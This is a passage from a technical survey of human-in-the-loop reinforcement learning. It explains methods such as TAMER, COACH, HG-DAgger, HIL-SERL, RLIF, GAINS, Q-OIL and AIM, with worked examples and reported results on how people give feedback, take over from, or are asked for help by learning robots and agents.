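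To allow for late presses in fast tasks, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, spread the credit over recent actions according to the probability that the person was responding to each one. In their Mountain Car task, the student acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that reactions take between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. The credit then works out as follows:

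| When the action was on screen, in seconds before the press | Part of this period inside the 0.2–0.6 range | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

Suppose the press is worth +1 and the model currently predicts 0.4, 0.8 and 0 for the last three actions in the table. The combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.4, so the error is 0.6. The student raises its estimates for the three actions, with larger increases for those that have more credit.

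Nine people trained TAMER students to play Tetris. After the trainers had done two practice runs, their students cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Self-taught programs from earlier studies cleared between 0 and 5 lines at that stage. Two of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the student further. Tetris suits this method well because the trainer has more than a second to judge each placement and the student can calculate exactly what the board will look like afterwards.

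In Mountain Car, 19 people trained students for 20 episodes at a time. On average, their students did better throughout than a Sarsa student tuned for its first three episodes. They also did better than one tuned for all 20 episodes during the first five episodes, and about equally well after that. Students of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the Sarsa student tuned for all 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

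### COACH: feedback relative to what the student usually does

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the student improves, so they chose a model that keeps adapting to recent feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this idea with online workers, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, but the dog followed a script. In the first two episodes, some workers saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden squares, others an alright dog that took a long detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

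Workers praised or punished the first step of that detour depending on how the dog had behaved before. The step's average rating was 9.8 from workers who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is more like an advantage than a reward. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the student's usual behaviour:

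A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in the state, weighted by how often the student takes each action. In state C, the Q-values are 900 for left, 880 for right and 600 for up. If a student behaves well everywhere else but nearly always goes up here, V is about 600, so going right has an advantage of 280 and deserves praise. Once the student nearly always goes left, V is about 900 and going right has an advantage of −20. The advantage of going left shrinks from 300 to almost nothing over the same period, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it.

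The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the student's policy, but weaker evidence for this exact formula. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the step has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average rating. The difference from the good-dog group's rating was not statistically significant.

Fading praise can mislead a TAMER student. If its estimate of the feedback for left drops from 3 to 1 because the trainer has become less enthusiastic, and its estimate for right stays at 2, the student switches to right. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a TAMER robot can unlearn a behaviour in this way.

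Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal f to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the student takes action a in state s, θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. A positive signal makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the teacher gives no signal, the policy stays the same. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the change larger for actions the student rarely tries. The teacher replaces the critic, the part of an actor-critic method that estimates whether an action went better than expected.

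COACH allows for the trainer's reaction time by applying each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of previous actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one signal can affect a stretch of behaviour. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer, so a designer should measure it for each new interface. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) a delay of one step, just over a second, worked.

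MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on noisy image features that the trainer couldn't see. They also proved that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found a gap in this result, because COACH leaves out the discount factor. Suppose a student can have a reward of 5 now or 10 after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, it should take the 5, since the later reward is worth only about 3.5 now. But if the trainer's signals are these rewards and the eligibility trace doesn't fade, COACH learns to wait for the 10.

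The E-COACH variant multiplies the trainer's signal at step t of an episode by γᵗ. It provably converges whether the trainer signals the immediate reward, the advantage, or simply 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other. This is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance how a trainer will choose signals. However, the proof assumes that the trainer uses one of these schemes consistently, and it doesn't rule out convergence to a policy that is only locally optimal.

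### Early, sporadic and late advice

A teacher who can give only limited help also has to decide how much to save for later. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared giving advice mainly at the start of training, at regular intervals throughout, and mainly near the end. Ten volunteers each completed five runs of 1 to 1.5 hours, with a target of giving input on about 1% of steps. In a 5 × 5 version of Pac-Man with two pellets and one ghost, early advice worked far better than the other two schedules.

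The design may account for part of that difference. The weight the student gave human input fell steadily from 1 to 0 over its 30,000 episodes, so even good advice had little effect near the end.

Early advice also doesn't have to be immediate. Torrey and Taylor's 7-feature students did not benefit significantly from 1,000 pieces of advice given in the first 1,000 states, but they learned faster when the teacher spread the same amount over 20 to 100 games. That is still early in a training period of several hundred games, and it lets the teacher respond to a wider range of situations.

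A teacher can also reduce its help separately in each state. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, set the probability of advice in a state to

1 − (student's experience) / (teacher's experience + d)

with an upper limit that falls over time. Experience here is the number of times an agent has changed a Q-value in that state, and a larger d makes the teacher continue for longer. With d = 0, a teacher with 20 updates advises a student with 5 updates 75% of the time, if the limit allows it. Once the student also reaches 20, the teacher stops. In a maze, this worked about as well as giving advice with the same probability everywhere, but used about a hundredth of the advice. In Mountain Car, it made students learn faster. The teachers were programs with only 20 episodes of training, so the scheme doesn't depend on an expert. A person could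 approximate it by giving less advice in places the student has often visited.

Timing can't compensate for bad advice. Yu and colleagues simulated a teacher in Cart-Pole, where the student balances a pole by moving a cart left or right. When the teacher advised at every step but was right only half the time, all four tested methods of using the advice did badly. When errors were frequent, methods that let advice influence the choice of action directly did much worse than methods that added it to rewards or Q-values, but the direct methods did better with real people in Pac-Man.

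Real people also trained better Pac-Man students than a simulated teacher with an optimal policy, even though both used the early schedule. The simulated teacher had only one winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several strategies. Studies with simulated teachers may therefore underestimate what people can do in tasks with more than one good solution.

### Advice that persists and spreads

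Most advising schemes use each piece of advice once. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (2020), Zhu, Cai and colleagues point out that in a noisy task, a student may need to take a recommended action more than once to learn it. Their students that could reuse earlier advice did significantly better than those that couldn't.

Persistent advising stores each state with the recommended action and reuses the advice if that state recurs. In a task with continuous measurements, the exact state almost never recurs. Broad-persistent advising therefore sorts states into a few groups and reuses the advice throughout a group, but a group may contain states that need different actions.

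Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replaced the groups with a neural network that converts the last 16 states into a list of numbers. They trained it to predict a trained teacher's actions, so that situations calling for similar actions produce similar lists. When no new advice arrives, the student proceeds as follows:

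1. It finds stored situations whose similarity to the present one exceeds a threshold, and takes up to five of the closest.
2. It combines their recommended actions by majority vote or, if actions are continuous, by averaging them.
3. It discards the result if the recommendations disagree too much.
4. Otherwise it takes the action with a probability that starts at 80% and declines as the advice ages.

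Liang and Cruz tested two kinds of network, LSTM and Mamba, in four simulated tasks. Inverted Pendulum is a version of Cart-Pole with continuous forces, and in Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk. In the last task, the agent couldn't observe the ant's velocity. The table gives the average number of times each method reused stored advice.

| Method | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant without velocity |
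|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state only | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of states | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM network | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba network | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The students with networks learned faster early in training in all four tasks. In Ant, they did so while reusing advice less often than students using the grouping method, which suggests that choosing the right advice mattered more than reusing it often. Some of the gain may come from training the network on the teacher's actions, which the other methods did not do.

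Continuing to reuse advice harmed learning in some continuous tasks. In Inverted Pendulum, rewards fell later in training, probably because the student kept averaging advice that no longer suited the situation. In Ant, a lower similarity threshold gave the student more advice and a better start, but later kept it from settling on a good policy. Liang and Cruz suggest making stored advice expire faster or combining fewer recommendations as training continues.

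The student also remained sensitive to errors in the advice. When Liang and Cruz reduced the simulated adviser's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the network could not recognise the bad recommendations and could retrieve them again in similar situations. The adviser also gave advice on half of all steps, far more often than a person could manage, so these results don't show how much a student could gain from reusing a few dozen human recommendations.

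## Taking over from the student during training

The student stays in control when the teacher only gives advice or feedback, which is a problem if, for example, a robot arm is about to crush a connector. Robotics researchers now often give the teacher a control device throughout training, so that the teacher can take over whenever the student goes wrong.

### The takeover loop

In a typical setup, a robot arm learns from camera images while an operator rests a hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in whichever direction the operator pushes or twists it. Training then runs as follows:

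1. The student looks at the camera images and the arm's position and proposes a small movement, perhaps ten times a second.
2. If the operator leaves the knob alone, the robot makes that movement.
3. If the operator moves the knob, the robot follows the operator instead, for as many steps as the correction takes.
4. The operator lets go, and the student continues from wherever the arm now is. One attempt can include several takeovers.
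5. The system stores every step and notes who chose the action.
6. A second process trains on the stored steps and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.

The operator needs a rule for when to take over and when to return control. Iavorskaia and colleagues had operators take over when the arm was likely to fail, cause damage or get into a position it could not recover from, and return control once recovery was possible. In some longer takeovers, the operator finishes the task. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from brief corrections because only the completed tasks give the student new examples of success.

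HIL-SERL, which many later studies use as a baseline, stores experience in two replay buffers. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and adds every takeover step. The second stores every training step, including the takeovers. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer, which gives the human's steps extra weight. Suppose the first buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 500 takeover steps, and the second holds 10,000 steps, including the same 500. In a batch of 256, with 128 steps from each buffer, a given takeover step appears 128/2,500 + 128/10,000 = 0.064 times on average, five times as often as one of the student's own steps.

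Systems differ mainly in what the student learns from the steps where the human takes over. It can copy the human's action, learn from the action's results, or treat the takeover as a sign that it did something wrong.

### Copying the correction: HG-DAgger

DAgger, an earlier method, asks an expert for the right action in states that the student visits. At each step, a weighted coin toss determines whether the robot carries out the expert's action or the student's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this works badly when the expert is human. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car do something else may feel that the steering lags and begin to overcorrect. The driver's actions then become poor examples for the student to learn from, and the car may become unstable.

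HG-DAgger (the HG stands for human-gated) gives the human full control until they choose to hand back. The robot's action in state x is

g(x) × (human's action) + (1 − g(x)) × (student's action)

where g(x) is 1 if the human considers the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The system keeps only the steps where g(x) = 1. After each round of driving, it adds them to the earlier demonstrations and trains the student to predict the human's action, as in behaviour cloning. The new data show the student how to get back to safety.

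Kelly and colleagues tested this with a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over the first 5,000 samples, a cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. A DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, while the HG-DAgger policy stayed on the road and hit nothing. They caution that so few events give only a hint that the method works.

Each time the driver took over, the researchers also recorded how much the outputs of several copies of the student differed. They used these records to set a threshold for dangerous uncertainty, which a student could also use to decide when it needs help. In simulation, a car that started with uncertainty below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions as one that started above it.

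HG-DAgger needs no reward function, but it assumes the human's corrections are close to the best possible, because the student has no way to find better ones. It also discards the student's own steps, so the student never learns which of its actions made the takeover necessary. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and respond quickly.

### Learning from the results: HIL-SERL

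Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of takeover but trained the student on rewards. HIL-SERL is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that someone else chose. For every stored step, whether the human's or the student's, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action that the student's current policy would choose in the next state. It then changes the policy to favour actions with higher Q-values, with some extra credit for staying varied.

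The student can therefore improve on a clumsy correction. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.97. Reaching the goal in 100 steps is then worth about 0.05 at the start, and reaching it in 50 is worth about 0.22. If the operator shows a slow way of inserting a plug and the student later finds a faster one, the faster way gets the higher value.

The reward comes from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. Luo and colleagues usually trained it on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect.

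Each finished policy was tested 100 times per task. HIL-SERL succeeded every time on every task in the table. The comparison policies learned by imitation, using HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers except where marked.

| Task | HIL-SERL training, hours | HIL-SERL success | Imitation success | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL / imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
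| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100% | 29% | 4.8 / 8.3 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 100% | 79% | 3.3 / 6.7 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 100% | 26% | 6.7 / 13.4 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 100% | 95% | 4.2 / 7.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 100% | 77% | 2.7 / 6.5 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 100% | 79% | 2.4 / 5.0 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 100% | 35% | 2.4 / 8.9 |
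| Assembling a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 100% | 41% | 8.8 / 20.3 |
| Handing over an object (two arms) | 2.5 | 100% | 79% | 13.6 / 16.1 |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 100% | 2% | 7.2 / 9.1 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower* | 1.25 | 100% | 8% | Not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan* | 1 | 100% | 46% | 3.8 / 3.9 |

*Takeovers don't suit these fast movements, so the comparison policy used plain behaviour cloning from 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for flipping.

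A policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Luo and colleagues also varied the starting conditions only modestly and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

The takeovers account for much of the success on the harder tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with more demonstrations (200 instead of the usual 20 to 30), success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the student failed at all three tasks.

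HIL-SERL doesn't use the moment of a takeover as a signal, so it assumes less about timing than a method that does. The length of takeovers still affects learning. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the Q-values early in training and can make learning unstable.

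Studies from 2026, which usually gave this baseline less training time, show where it struggles. After 45 minutes of training in Iavorskaia and colleagues' study, the baseline never succeeded at routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in. Its successful attempts on their three insertion tasks were the fastest of any method, but on one task some of these were too fast, with the student pushing a lid straight through an opening instead of inserting one edge first.

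ReF-HIL is designed to make better use of the human's successes. It uses them to estimate the value of good actions, and keeps the student's Q-values for those actions from falling below that estimate. It also learns a region around the human's actions. The student may choose the highest-value action within this region, and training pulls it back when it goes outside. On five real tasks, the robot first reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. Overall, Luo, Wang and colleagues found that ReF-HIL learned faster and succeeded more often than HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL.

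### Treating the takeover as a penalty: RLIF

A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision sets a poor example for the student. The car should have slowed down earlier, and a student that copies the driver will learn to brake at the last moment. The decision to intervene is still informative, because it shows that something had already gone wrong.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the task reward with a signal based only on the decision to take over. The student receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. An off-policy algorithm spreads the penalty to earlier actions, so the student learns to avoid the actions that lead up to the collision as well as the last one before it. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads inevitably to a takeover three steps later gets a Q-value of −0.81, because the −1 arrives two steps after the action's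 own reward.

This assumes that people recognise bad behaviour better than they can correct it, and that they are more likely to step in when the student's action is worse. Luo and colleagues built simulated teachers on that assumption. Such a teacher takes over with high probability when a reference Q-function rates its own action above the student's by more than δ. A separate policy, which may be much worse, then supplies the corrective actions.

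They also proved an upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the teacher's policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

The reference policy is the one behind the teacher's judgement, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the teacher's shortfall. If the best possible score is 100, the teacher's driving scores 60 and the reference policy scores 95, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. The result holds only if the teacher intervenes as the model assumes.

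The table gives some of their simulation results. A score of 100 matches a strong reference agent. In the Pen task, a robotic hand turns a pen, and in the other two, a simulated body has to move forward.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, takeovers mostly after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
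| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF's students far outperformed weak teachers when the takeovers were well timed. In Walker, timing affected results greatly with the worst teacher but hardly at all with the best. HG-DAgger's results also depended on what triggered a takeover. HG-DAgger scored 113 with random takeovers by the best Walker teacher, slightly above RLIF.

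These teachers judged the student with a Q-function, which people don't have, and the students did worse when Luo and colleagues made it less accurate. The researchers also tested the method with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds of training.

The three methods make different demands on the person:

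| | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps the student learns from | The human's only | All, with extra weight on the human's | All |
| What it tries to do | Match the human's action | Earn the task reward | Avoid takeovers |
| Task reward needed | No | Yes | No |
| Assumption about skill | Corrections are nearly optimal | Corrections lead somewhere useful | Corrections may be poor |
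| Assumption about timing | The human steps in before it is too late | The moment carries no information, but long takeovers can distort values | Takeovers follow bad actions closely and consistently |

### How consistent the timing is: GAINS

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about timing. They collected 100 videos of π0, a general-purpose robot model, failing across 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, which is over 3.3 seconds.

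A robot that acts ten times a second takes about three actions in a third of a second, and 33 in 3.3 seconds. RLIF could therefore penalize a different action each time the same person watched the same failure. The study had only two operators, who watched recordings instead of supervising a live robot. After the first viewing they knew how each video ended, which could have changed when they chose to step in.

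GAINS doesn't try to estimate the delay. Its student receives 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, and learns the spread of possible returns for each action as well as the average. Suppose it represents the spread with four equally likely values:

| Action | Possible returns | Average | Average of the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box quickly | −1, 0, 10, 10 | 4.75 | −0.5 |
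| Push the box slowly | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

GAINS samples several actions from the policy and chooses the one with the best predicted outcomes in the lower part of its range. It therefore pushes more slowly than a student that considers only average outcomes. GAINS uses this cautious rule only to choose actions. It still updates the policy using averages, and it drops the highest estimates from its training targets to limit overoptimism.

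Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks. People decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrections, so every method received help of the same quality. In the task of pushing several boxes into place, GAINS reached 94% success, which they report as a 44% improvement over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. They had given RLIF the same success reward, because without it the student learned mainly to avoid takeovers and soon got worse. On two easier tasks, AWAC, a method that imitates the more successful stored actions, did about as well as GAINS, probably because the programs' corrections were reliable.

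On real robots, GAINS learned in 35 to 60 minutes to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success. By the end, its attempts were shorter than the human demonstrations. RLIF did poorly on the USB task, where the operator's view was partly blocked and small errors mattered.

The cautious choice of actions accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, success on the box task fell by 13.4% and the total number of safety violations rose by 28 on average. But too much caution slowed learning, because the student avoided actions that could lead to success. Raising the limit on the influence of large errors had a larger effect. In standard training, this limit weakens the signal from a rare reward of 10, so GAINS raises it to match the reward. Without this change, success fell by 30.7%.

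### Exploring where people lead: Q-OIL

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising a student as it learned. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots each used HIL-SERL to train a simulated arm on three tasks. To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a strong agent on each task and used its estimates of how good each state and action was.

People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, even if its latest action was no worse than usual. This is a problem for RLIF, which penalizes the last action before a takeover, and for the simulated teachers that Luo, Dong and colleagues used to test it. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated teacher that instead compares the value of the current state with its value nine steps earlier, and is more likely to intervene if the value has not risen enough. It predicted real takeovers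 better than a teacher that judged single actions, but only about one in six of the takeovers it predicted matched a real one.

The corrections were also poor. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than at the start. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations, on a measure of how much an action lengthens the route to the goal (1 is the best possible). The human's action was better than the student's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. People also sometimes led the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side.

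Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It gives the student a small bonus b for each step under human control and learns two sets of Q-values:

- Task values move towards r + γ Q_task(s′, a′).
- Optimistic values move towards r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

The policy follows the optimistic values and also slightly imitates the human's actions. Because both targets use the task values for the next state, the bonus stays with the takeover steps. With a single set of values, it would spread back to earlier steps, including the mistake that caused the takeover. If b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that mistake could gain 0.09 once the student had learned to choose the human's next action. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used one set of values, performance fell as they increased the bonus, but with two sets it remained stable as they varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus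 also loses influence as training continues, because takeovers make up a shrinking share of the stored steps.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger learned something, but HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn either task in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. At ten actions a second, 12,000 steps is 20 minutes of training, much less than Luo, Xu and colleagues reported for HIL-SERL. The result shows that Q-OIL learns faster from a small amount of experience, but the experiment did not test which method would do better with more.

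One person supervised all the training on three tasks with a real robot arm. Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods and required almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model controlling two arms. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, but had no bonus.

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Share of training steps under human control, with / without |
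|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% / 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% / 23.8% |

The backpack policies were tested 30 times and the pouring policies only ten. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers. With simulated teachers that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive.

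### Signs of trouble

If takeovers usually begin with an emergency stop, or with the arm already jammed, the operator is stepping in too late. One remedy is to penalise several of the steps before the takeover. Iavorskaia and colleagues reduce the rewards for the last three steps, by 0.05 for the step just before the takeover, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the earliest. They do this only for the first two takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. At seven actions a second, the three steps cover a little over 0.4 seconds. ReF-HIL lowers the value of up to ten earlier actions, or one second at its control rate. Both windows are long enough for a delay of a third of a second, but neither would cover the 3.3-second differences in the GAINS study. A much longer window would also penalise actions that had nothing to do with the failure, so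 it may be better to slow the robot down.

Tiredness is harder to notice. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues point out in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2022) that human teachers make mistakes, are inconsistent and have to adapt as the student's behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues name fatigue as one cause of inconsistent takeovers but did not measure its effect. An operator could mark the same few failure videos at the start and end of a session, and a longer delay the second time would suggest that it is time to stop.

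A tired operator may also intervene less, so the intervention rate can fall even if the student hasn't improved. The success rate during training can mislead too, because it may include attempts that the human rescued. Zhang and colleagues counted every real-robot attempt with a takeover as a failure. Iavorskaia and colleagues paused training at fixed intervals and tested the student from the same 50 starting positions, without human help.

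In the HIL-SERL experiments, the intervention rate eventually fell to zero, while under HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently. A rate that stays high may mean that the student is not making good use of the corrections. When Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the penalties before takeovers on their easy peg task, the operator still had to intervene regularly after 30 minutes, although the policy succeeded 92% of the time in tests. When they instead removed the part of training that imitates corrections, success reached only 20%.

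The student may also lack information that the operator has. In one version of the cable task, the robot's two wrist cameras could not see the obstacle during routing, so even with a perfect correction the student could not tell what the operator was steering around. The method of Iavorskaia and colleagues finished at 88% success in that version, and at 100% with a third camera that showed the whole scene.

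## When the student asks for help

An operator who decides when to take over has to watch the student throughout training. If the student decides, the operator can do other work until a request comes. The student then needs a trigger, a rule for when to ask for help. Because it can't directly measure whether it is about to make a mistake, every trigger relies on a substitute that is sometimes wrong, such as the gaps between the student's Q-values, its distance from states it has already visited, the disagreement among several copies of its network, or its recent progress.

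### Gaps and distances

Suppose a beginner reaches the three states from the earlier advising example. By the teacher's Q-values, left is the best action in all three, and a wrong action could lose 300 in A and C but only 50 in B. Amir and colleagues tested two triggers that use the student's Q-values instead of the teacher's to compute state importance. Under Ask Important, the student requests help if the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in a state is above a threshold, set at 50 for Pac-Man. Under Ask Uncertain, Clouse's rule from 1996, the student requests help if the gap is below a threshold, set at 30.

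| State | Student's Q-value for left | Right | Up | Student's gap | Ask Important | Ask Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 345 | 400 | 410 | 65 | Asks | Stays silent |
| B | 420 | 350 | 340 | 80 | Asks | Stays silent |
| C | 395 | 400 | 405 | 10 | Stays silent | Asks |

Without help, this student would correctly go left in B but would go up in A and C, the worst choice in both. Ask Important therefore prevents the mistake in A but not the one in C, and it wastes a request in B. Ask Uncertain prevents only the mistake in C.

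With these thresholds, the two rules can never apply in the same state. Under Ask Important, the student asks for help in states where a wrong action might have serious consequences. Under Ask Uncertain, it asks where it has little reason to prefer one action to another, which includes many states where the choice makes no difference, such as a quiet part of the maze with pellets in every direction. Once the student has learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values near a ghost spread out, so under Ask Uncertain it stops asking in some of the riskiest states. Ask Important works less well early in training, because a student that has rarely met a ghost doesn't yet have a large gap between its Q-values near one.

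A third trigger, Ask Unfamiliar, uses the distance between states instead of Q-values. The student asks for help if the nearest state it has visited is further away than a threshold, which Amir and colleagues set at the average of such distances. Suppose a state's two features are the distances to the nearest pellet and the nearest ghost. If the student is at (3, 8) and the nearest state it has visited is (4, 6), the distance is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so with a threshold of 1.5 it asks for help. The result depends on how the designer scales the features. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) note in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that such distances work poorly when observations have many dimensions, as camera images do.

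In Pac-Man, students that used any of the three triggers to ask for help did better than students learning alone, but not as well as students whose teacher decided when to help using the best rule. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be useful in tasks such as driving, where one error can be disastrous. They expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to work better for a robot that is mapping new territory and can immediately reverse any move.

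### Disagreement, novelty and risk

A small gap between Q-values can mean either that the actions are equally good or that the student has learned nothing about them. Using several copies of the network can help tell these cases apart. Each copy starts from different random weights, so their estimates tend to agree where the student has plenty of data and differ where it has little. Suppose five copies estimate the value of left in state C. If their estimates range from 200 to 600, the student asks for help. If all five give about 395, it doesn't ask, even though it is about to go the wrong way. To save computation, the copies can share all but the last layers of the network.

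A student that imitates a teacher can apply the same test to its actions. Ensemble-DAgger, a relative of DAgger, requests help when the variance of the copies' proposed actions exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues used five copies and a threshold of 0.001. If the copies propose steering by −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, the variance is 0.005 and the car asks for help. If they propose −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the variance is 0.0002 and the car continues without help.

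ThriftyDAgger adds a test for risk. The student requests help if a state is novel, judged by disagreement among its copies, or risky, judged by an estimate of how likely it is to fail the task from there. If a car has driven along a cliff edge many times, its copies may agree, but the estimated risk can still trigger a request. The thresholds are ranks instead of fixed numbers. Cai and colleagues set them at the most novel 5% and the riskiest 1% of states.

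*ASKDAGGER* (2025) gives two reasons for the student to ask for help in uncertain or risky states. Asking may prevent a failure during training, and each demonstration teaches the student more, so it needs fewer of them. The first reason assumes that uncertainty correlates with failure.

This assumption can fail, leading the student to miss a danger or request help it doesn't need. The copies learn from the same data and receive the same observations, so they can all miss the same danger. In one of Cai and colleagues' test drives, a car ahead turned suddenly, which called for a takeover, but the variance stayed below the threshold. In another, a more experienced student took a curve correctly, but the variance rose enough to trigger a request. Having two teachers can also cause needless requests. If one always passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the copies may keep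 disagreeing however many demonstrations the student receives.

### AIM: learning when the teacher would step in

Cai and colleagues' own method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns a trigger from examples of takeovers. The student imitates the teacher and receives no task reward. Training runs as follows:

1. During the first one or two attempts, the teacher watches throughout and takes over as in HG-DAgger.
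2. From the stored steps, AIM learns a score Q_I(s, a) for how likely the teacher would be to intervene if the student took action a in state s.
3. The student then works alone. At each step, it proposes an action and requests help if the score of that action exceeds a threshold β.
4. While the teacher is in control, the student keeps proposing actions. It takes control back once its proposal is close enough to the teacher's action.
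5. The student learns to predict the teacher's actions, and AIM updates the score and β.

The score uses the form of a Q-function, but it doesn't estimate reward. If a_H is the teacher's action in a stored state and a_R is the action the current student would take there, AIM reduces the average of

(Q_I(s, a_H) + 1)² + f × (Q_I(s, a_R) − 1)²

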